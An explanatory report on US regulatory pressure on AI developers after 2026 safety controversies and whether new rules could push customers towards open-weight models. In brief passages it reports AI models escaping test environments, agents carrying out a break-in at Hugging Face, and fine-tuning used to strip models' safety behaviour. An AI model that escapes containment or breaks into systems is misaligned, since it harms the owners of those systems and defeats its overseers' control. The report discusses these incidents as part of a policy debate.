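# Regulatory pressure on AI developers after public controversy, and its effect on competition from open models

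## What are open and closed AI models, and how could regulation shift competition between them?

On 25 November 2026, four United States senators were calling for immediate action on advanced AI, after the news site Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly fear their companies' most powerful models cannot be safely released. Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, and Bernie Sanders wanted to halt the development of advanced AI, according to Mills (2026) in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*.

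OpenAI and Anthropic make large language models, the programs behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Both companies sell access to their best models but keep them on private servers. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models for anyone to download and run. New rules aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore push customers towards the downloadable models. If so, a campaign for safer AI would have increased the use of models that nobody can recall after release. How likely this is depends partly on how the models work and who pays for them.

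### Weights, and what a customer gets

A language model is essentially a large collection of numbers called weights, and a large model can have trillions of them. Training means feeding the model vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The finished weights hold much of what the model has learned (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it, but the hardware can be a serious obstacle. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means the same as weights. Even in a compressed format that uses half a byte for each, they fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so running K3 takes a server full of specialised chips.

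With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights. Customers use the model through an app, or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), and pay by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. The developer or a partner supplies the computers, updates the model and screens users' requests. Closed services also tend to come with security and privacy arrangements already in place. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists security audits, compliance with American health-privacy law and an option for the provider to keep none of the customer's data. However, the customer never possesses the model and has to accept any changes the developer makes.

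An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same definition, and counts a model as open even if its developer publishes nothing else and attaches conditions to its use. A hospital or bank can run such a model on its own machines without sending sensitive records to an outside company. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the organisation's own examples. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but on their own terms and usually with less freedom. Businesses also like the assurance that nobody is using their data to train a competing product, which Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) lists as an attraction alongside price.

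Open models may be free to download, but running them costs money. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge of using open models, and 24% named maintenance and updates. Developers can avoid running a model themselves by renting it from a hosting company, which runs the published weights on its own hardware and charges by the token. For the customer, this feels much like a closed service, except that several hosts can offer the same model, and a dissatisfied customer can switch hosts or bring the model in-house.

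A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, illustrates the difference between open and closed models. Hugging Face first tried closed models through their commercial APIs, but the models' safety guardrails blocked its requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines to contain the attack, as Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) recounts. An attacker could also use an open model to avoid a developer's guardrails.

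### Open-weight is not open-source

Politicians and journalists often call all these models "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and may study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

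Few open releases include the data information that the definition requires, and none of the sixteen notable ones that Mozilla examined did. A Swiss public consortium showed that it is possible by publishing the weights, data and training code of a national model. But the usual open-weight release lets outsiders run a model without knowing what went into it, and James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University who spoke to Krywko, thinks organisations should be cautious about adopting models on those terms. Kimi K3 also falls short on permission, because its licence requires some large commercial users to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A statute that exempts "open-source" AI might therefore not cover K3, depending on how it defines the term.

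### Who the developers are and how they earn

The leading closed developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models respectively. Apart from any free access Anthropic and OpenAI offer, people can use their best models only by paying the company or a partner. In September 2026 the research firm Rhodium Group put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue (recent monthly revenue, scaled up to a year) at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion (China Money Network, *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue*, 2026). Google also has its advertising and cloud businesses to draw on.

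Most of the prominent open developers are Chinese: Moonshot, which makes Kimi; DeepSeek, whose models share its name; and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes Qwen. By March 2026, others had built more than 100,000 derivative models on Qwen, the largest such family on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission (Luong, 2026). Open developers outside China include Mistral, a French company, and Reflection, an American start-up that aims to build open-weight models.

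Several firms release both open and closed models. OpenAI and Google publish smaller open-weight models (gpt-oss and Gemma) but offer their most capable systems only through services they control. Meta did much to popularise open weights with its Llama models in 2023. Nvidia publishes the open-weight Nemotron family but makes its money from chips, which both open and closed models need. So "open" and "closed" describe models better than they describe companies, and a rule that hurts one part of a firm's business may help another.

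Earning money from a model that anyone can download is harder. Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the smaller MiniMax together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, Zhang's Chinese news report on a study by the research group Epoch AI. The study identifies five sources of income: consumer apps, API sales, custom systems for companies and governments, licence fees, and indirect gains to a firm's other businesses.

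The difficulty is clearest in API sales. On 26 August 2026, Zhipu published the weights of its model GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling access to it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to competing hosts. Other hosts were selling the same model within hours. By 15 September there were 26 of them, eight with lower prices than Zhipu. In those twenty days, Zhipu's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22%, while total use of the model grew by 17%. DeepSeek is in a similar position. By the study's estimate, it receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

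One reason Chinese firms publish their models' weights is a shortage of computing power. American export controls limit their access to advanced chips, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3. Publishing the weights lets hosting companies elsewhere serve the customers that Moonshot cannot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this in effect unlocks computing capacity that other people have paid for. Alibaba has a different reason, because it owns a cloud platform. The platform charges by the token for Qwen and for rivals' models, and developers who adopt an open model go on to buy computing and storage, as Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* describes. Investors cover much of the remaining costs. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* concludes that Chinese AI firms' continued expansion probably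 depends on stock market conditions.

Cloud platforms that host Chinese open-weight models usually pay the original developer nothing, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), but this may change. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires anyone who sells models as a service and has annualised revenue above $20 million to reach a commercial agreement with the company. Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3 on their clouds. Goldman Sachs expects that other developers could follow with "paid weights", according to *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026). It is uncertain whether such licences would be enforceable, because the law has not settled who, if anyone, owns copyright in a model's weights.

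A business that switches to an open model doesn't necessarily become a customer of the model's developer. One that leaves Claude for Kimi K3 may pay an American cloud company, with Moonshot getting a minority share of the money or nothing.

### Nobody can recall published weights

The developer of a closed model can change it overnight, refuse service to a particular user or country, or switch the model off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot do any of this to copies people have already downloaded. It can take down the download page, but anyone who has the file can keep using it and pass it on. In 2023, Meta tried to restrict its first Llama model to approved users, but copies spread over peer-to-peer networks.

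Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer does not, by default, see what people do with a published model. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but malicious users can simply ignore it, and anyone able to fine-tune the model can train away its safety behaviour. (Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of closed models too, where the developer allows it.)

In July 2026, a group of companies including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Reflection signed a public letter defending open weights, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that prohibition is still the wrong response. They say that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that open release lets many outside researchers look for flaws. They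 also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

The main attraction of an open model for a customer can be that its developer can't withdraw it after release, which is the same property that alarms regulators. The abrupt shutdown of two leading American models in 2026, Mythos and Claude Fable 5, revived worries about depending on systems that someone else can turn off. Rhodium Group thinks the episode helped Chinese open-weight models.

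A government cannot recall a model's weights once they are released, but it can forbid cloud companies to serve them. A model the size of K3 needs so much hardware that many of its users will depend on hosting companies, which know what they are running. A ban would therefore affect a good deal of ordinary business use, though it would not stop a determined user with a private server.

### The claim, in four links

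The argument that safety disputes end up helping open models has four steps. First, a controversy produces demands for rules. Second, the rules burden closed developers more than open ones. Third, customers respond by moving to open models. Fourth, other states and countries copy the rules, which spreads the effect. Each step can fail even if the others hold, so the argument is weaker than it may sound. If each of the first three steps had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all three would hold only about one time in three.

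Most demands for regulation do not become law. A controversy can fade, a legislature can lack the votes, or companies can make enough voluntary promises to reduce the pressure.

If rules do pass, it is unclear which developers they would burden most. A law that applies only above some level of revenue or spending would cover Anthropic and OpenAI first and might miss a smaller firm that publishes its weights. A foreign developer with no local office may be out of the law's reach altogether. The argument that regulation favours open models relies on a law of this kind. But a law might instead require every developer of a powerful model to be able to shut it down within a day of a serious incident. Anthropic could comply by turning off a service, but Moonshot could not comply once people had downloaded its weights, so its only lawful option would be to stop publishing them. The same public alarm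 could produce either law, so regulation might favour closed models just as easily as open ones.

Instead of moving to an open model, customers can accept a more expensive or more restricted service, switch to another closed developer, or use less AI. Open models are at least close enough in quality to be an option. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places in a widely used ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and open models held the next four. Mozilla cites an average lag of about four months between open models and closed ones. Open models are also much cheaper. According to Rhodium figures reported by Huxiu, a standard task costs 4 to 50 cents on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the most expensive tier of Claude. Because some customers would switch for the lower price anyway, a rise in the use of open models after a new law would not by itself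 show that the law had caused it.

The first three steps could happen within a single country even if no other country copied its rules, but copying determines the size of the effect. Governments elsewhere may adopt the same rule, adopt it with an exemption for open models, or treat another country's restrictions as a reason to build on models that no foreign authority can switch off. If many of them copied a rule that also bound hosting companies, customers looking for an open alternative would have fewer places to run one.

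## How does a dispute over a company's safety views become a demand for restrictions?

AI researchers had publicly warned about their own companies' products for years before September 2026, when one researcher's resignation led dozens of members of Congress to call for urgent action within three days. Political science research on similar bursts of attention in other industries helps explain why legislators had proposals ready so quickly and why the companies had limited control over those proposals.

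### How a crisis revives old proposals

John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government in the late 1970s to find out how new health and transport policies came about. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that proposals mostly develop separately from the problems they end up addressing. Specialists refine a proposal for years, often while nobody in power is interested. When a problem becomes urgent and the political mood is favourable, a "policy window" opens, and its supporters present the proposal as the answer. The window soon closes because attention moves on or legislators feel they have dealt with the problem.

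Disasters often create an opportunity to pass new restrictions. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), calls such disasters "focusing events". They are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or reveal the possibility of worse, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials do. One of his cases is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Birkland also found that disasters tend to change policy less when no organised group is ready to make use of them.

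Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares political fights over corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. When voters took no interest, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians and journalists relied on their expertise. Once an issue became prominent, politicians could win or lose votes over it, and lobbying counted for less. An AI company that publicises the dangers of AI therefore makes regulation more likely, but it may end up with much harsher rules than it asked for.

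### October 2025: Clark's speech and Sacks's reply

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave his own version of the policy window argument in a conference speech in Berkeley, California, published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" (Clark, 2025). He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said he was both optimistic and deeply afraid. His requests were mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, on harm to users' mental health and on models that misbehave. He thought a crisis was sure to come, and he wanted policy ideas and a disclosure system to be ready for it.

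Clark published the speech on 13 October. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the firms it regulates. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state rulemaking that he thought was damaging start-ups.

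This complaint predated the speech. At the end of September, California's governor had signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The remark about air cover sounds more sinister to people who already distrust Anthropic. Sacks thought it fitted a company planning to profit from a panic. Clark gave nearly the opposite explanation, saying he wanted simple rules early to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he believes nuclear power suffered. The speech is compatible with both accounts, since a company can sincerely fear AI and still gain from the rules it proposes.

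Others soon took sides. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country. Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, endorsed Sacks in one word. Reid Hoffman, whose investment firm had put money into Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

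Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He would have preferred a single federal standard, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

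The next government action went against regulation. On 11 December President Donald Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some broadband funding, and the order called for draft legislation to override state laws that conflict with it. The order does not mention Anthropic, and there is little reason to think that Clark's speech caused it. Earlier in 2025, the administration's allies in Congress had tried to pass a ten-year block on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The row over the speech gave them another chance to argue for blocking these laws.

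### September 2026: Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he spent the last four months. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can improve itself.

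Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

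Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Researchers had resigned over safety before, and in February Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported a cluster of such departures and warnings. But the political reaction was broader this time, as Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) noted, and included lawmakers who rarely take strong positions on AI.

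Incidents over the summer are one likely reason. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and gained access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, were behind the July break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the resignation, which harmed nobody. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's handling of the break-in the day after Coxon's posts. He called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour, and sent it sixteen questions, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

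Most of the proposals that legislators promoted that week already existed. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill in 2025 for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, and now pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require a "kill switch" that a human could activate. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, also from opposing parties, promoted their more comprehensive FRONTIER Act. Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had "breathed new life" into such proposals. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, mentioned a bill he was preparing with the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite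 a while".

The companies also repeated earlier requests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Amodei had argued in a blog post earlier in the year that transparency was no longer enough and called for binding regulation. The day after Coxon's posts, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting.

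The resignation therefore looks more like an occasion for these demands than their cause. It did attract new supporters and produce a few newer ideas. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI, and Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, suggested a bipartisan select committee. But the committee idea was not entirely new, since Lieu had already been pitching it to Democratic leaders in private, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

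The leaders who decide what Congress votes on were less moved. The House had only four working days left before a six-week recess for the November elections, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, gave no sign of planning a broad AI bill. Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". Some Democrats also had doubts. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of those who make them. Other Democrats were content to wait until 2027, when they hoped to hold a majority.

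### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders promised a bill the day after Coxon's posts. He unveiled it on 23 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their staff had probably started earlier, since two weeks is a short time to design a new government department. Even so, this proposal has the closest link to the resignation.

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Under the bill, a system qualifies as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

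A bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Other advanced AI would face a pause until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before building a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public. A company that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison.

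The definitions are very broad. Existing chatbots can deceive people in some circumstances, so a strict reading of the precursor rule might cover products on sale now. The magazine Reason made a similar objection in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited by the prospect of medical breakthroughs. But the bill's scope would depend largely on how the new department interpreted the definitions.

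The bill would not obviously help open models. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so the words "easily be modified" could cover a model that was below the limit when its developer published it. The ban on deployment could also stop American cloud companies from hosting such a model. Sanders and Casar's summary gives no exemption for open release. The bill's main gap is that American law could not easily stop a Chinese developer from training a model in China. The bill addresses this by making it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. Some people in the technology industry oppose a US pause until such an agreement exists.

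Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, endorsed the bill, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The Alliance for Secure AI, although it campaigns for AI safety, declined to back the ban. It praised the sponsors but asked for a "more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules.

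### Reasons to discount the warnings

On 5 October Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei objecting to the same statements that Sanders had treated as grounds for a ban. His letter quoted Coxon, Hubinger's 10% estimate and Amodei's own 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing commentary", and wanted him to talk more about how AI could protect national security, according to *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026).

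Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Moreno asked how it could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that might lead to their extinction. The question is fair, but it fits poorly with the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, since warnings that frighten investors make poor advertising. Sceptics can answer that investors may be attracted to a product described as powerful enough to end the world. Moreno's letter put the valuation under discussion at close to $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue, so the warnings had evidently not deterred all investors.

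Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had left his White House post, was still making his regulatory capture charge in August 2026. Trump's objection in September reflected a different view of the companies' interests. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. If strong rules would ruin the companies that request them, it is hard to see what those companies would gain by capturing the regulator. The two positions are compatible only if the companies expect much weaker rules than the ones Trump had in mind.

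Some writers on the left also distrust the companies. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, call mass panic "the most hostile setting for sound public policy" and argue that the government could use existing laws. After the resignation, Amodei published an essay that urged the industry to slow down and suggested letting the largest AI firms coordinate their approach. Wimbish and Dayen see this as the beginnings of a cartel. They also suspect that the companies are interested in slowing down more because of the enormous cost of building new models than because of any fear of them.

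The cost explanation is somewhat plausible, because a company spending heavily would benefit if all its rivals agreed to spend less. But it doesn't explain Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. The companies' motives also don't show whether their models are dangerous. A legislator might reasonably distrust Amodei's proposal to coordinate with competitors and still want an independent body to test Anthropic's models.

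### 18 November 2026: "not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the statement most directly about Anthropic. In 2023 Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both signed the centre's one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. The new statement, of 18 November 2026, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

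The organisers also cited Anthropic's February change to its policy on pausing. They say the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes the change more mildly, saying Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk. By either account, Anthropic promised less than before, and without a law, nobody outside the company could hold it to the original promise. That is an argument for binding rules on every developer, even though the organisers' statement singles out Anthropic.

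The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want faster AI development. These groups want nearly opposite policies, but both can agree that Anthropic isn't safe. A safety researcher may hope the statement leads to stricter rules for Anthropic, while an accelerationist may hope it makes legislators less willing to take Anthropic's advice on rules for everyone else. So a long list of signatures is weak evidence of support for any particular restriction.

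The statement also reached investors, because Anthropic's shares began trading the same week. Investors can put pressure on a company without waiting for Congress, for example by asking for more disclosure or paying less for its shares. By 25 November the shares had slipped below their price at flotation, but Anthropic faced other bad publicity that week, so the fall is weak evidence of the statement's effect.

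### 24 and 25 November 2026: two Axios reports

The November dispute combined two stories that are easy to confuse. The first was Axios's report of 24 November on employees' fears about releasing their companies' most powerful models. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mills's summary the next day, some employees thought the problem was technical and fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

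The second story, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026), concerned what people should do if AI becomes far more capable than they are. It reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars, that if machines prove safer than people at some task, insisting on human control leads to avoidable deaths. Mills quoted Amodei telling an interviewer in February that "life-critical" decisions are ones "we really want to turn over" to AI. She also reported his view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

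Rival executives sounded firmer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but Mills's report presented their remarks as a rebuke to the company.

Amodei replied on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task, such as designing a drug. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, such as AI building its own successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report, as Castro (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

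Altman's and Amodei's positions are close when stated carefully. Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei also wants AI to remain subject to democratic control. Both of their companies sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports Amodei's complaint that his rivals used slogans about human control without changing their products, which he called "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He has a point, although Anthropic also profits from a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its competitors do.

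The four senators who demanded restrictions that week were responding to the first story, that employees doubted their companies could control the models. Kelly called for independent examiners and Sanders for a halt. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said that inaction was "not an option", and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until the following year. The argument over free will mostly gave executives a chance to distinguish themselves from one another. It may matter later, because some AI leaders privately fear that talk of ceding decisions is feeding a public backlash.

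Sanders was repeating his demand from September, when he introduced a bill to pause advanced AI. Kelly's request overlapped with the independent assessments that OpenAI itself had asked Congress to require. The report of 24 November made both demands more urgent, but neither began with it.

### No new federal law by December

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). Casar had begun to promote a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. A narrower bill might attract some people who found the original too sweeping, including those who share Amodei's worry about AI systems building their successors.

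The precedents for action after a crisis are mixed. Solender points out that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns in the two years after the pandemic began to ease and a mob attacked the Capitol. Those laws needed leaders who were willing to hold a vote, and the AI bills had none in September. The *Exxon Valdez* law took more than a year to pass, even though everyone could see the disaster on television. Three months of inaction on AI therefore don't show that the demands have failed, but the longer Congress waits, the more time the public has to lose interest.

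OpenAI offered a voluntary alternative on 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. An agreement among a few leading companies could make a law seem less urgent, but it would not bind developers who had not signed, including those who publish their models' weights.

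## Who lobbies for which AI rules, and do they stand to gain?

An AI company that asks for regulation may fear its own technology, or it may expect the rules to hurt its competitors more than itself. Economists published three influential explanations of such requests in the 1970s and 1980s. Each predicts differently which companies will back which rules, so the lobbying record of 2026 can help to choose between them.

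### Three explanations of why companies want rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms may each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they will pay to lobby for it. Millions of customers share the cost, and few notice. Stigler thought an industry might want subsidies, fixed prices, barriers against new competitors or help against substitute products. One of his tests used American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where many farmers had trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. If Stigler's account fits AI, the large closed developers should unite behind rules that keep out newcomers or hamper substitutes, most obviously open models.

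Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its title from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The two groups didn't need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to support those politicians. For AI, this suggests looking for rules that both safety campaigners and a well-placed company support, though the campaigners can be sincere even when their work helps the company.

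Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a burden it shares with its rivals. Suppose a company spends $6 to supply something that sells for $10, and its rivals spend $9. A new rule adds 50 cents to the company's costs and $2 to theirs. If the rivals raise their prices in response, the market price might reach $11, and the company would make $4.50 on each sale instead of $4. The company gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own costs, and the higher price doesn't drive away too many customers. It can gain this way without bankrupting a rival or winning an exemption.

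So a company can't prove its good faith merely by showing that a rule would cost it money. How that cost compares with its rivals' costs matters more. If companies are trying to raise rivals' costs, large developers may well disagree, each favouring the rule it can satisfy most cheaply.

### What seventeen policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts to look for signs of regulatory capture in the United States. They asked which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how.

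Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13. Ten experts mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence researchers, for instance through funding. Nine mentioned control over the information that reaches officials. Seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

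The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others. David Sacks made nearly the opposite charge, that Anthropic was using fear to obtain heavy regulation. Either outcome could benefit a company, but showing that capture had occurred would take different evidence in each case.

The study can't establish how much influence companies had. Its sample of seventeen interviews is small, and its counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviews also took place before the disputes of 2026, which made several companies' proposals public.

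### Rival bills in Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added AI safety rules to an economic development bill. The rules would require leading developers to undergo independent reviews of their most advanced models at least every 120 days. Reviewers would assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion in property damage. The public would see the findings, but the state could not use them to halt development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

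Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred Illinois's approach, which requires an annual audit, mainly to check whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures required by law. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit resembles a yearly car inspection, while the Massachusetts reviews would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. He also warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

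OpenAI later endorsed a milder Massachusetts bill. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that this bill left out the independent testing and didn't let the state's attorney general sue companies that break the rules. (According to Axios, Anthropic's preferred version would require testing every six months, not every 120 days.) The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also disagreed with Anthropic about the Senate's proposal.

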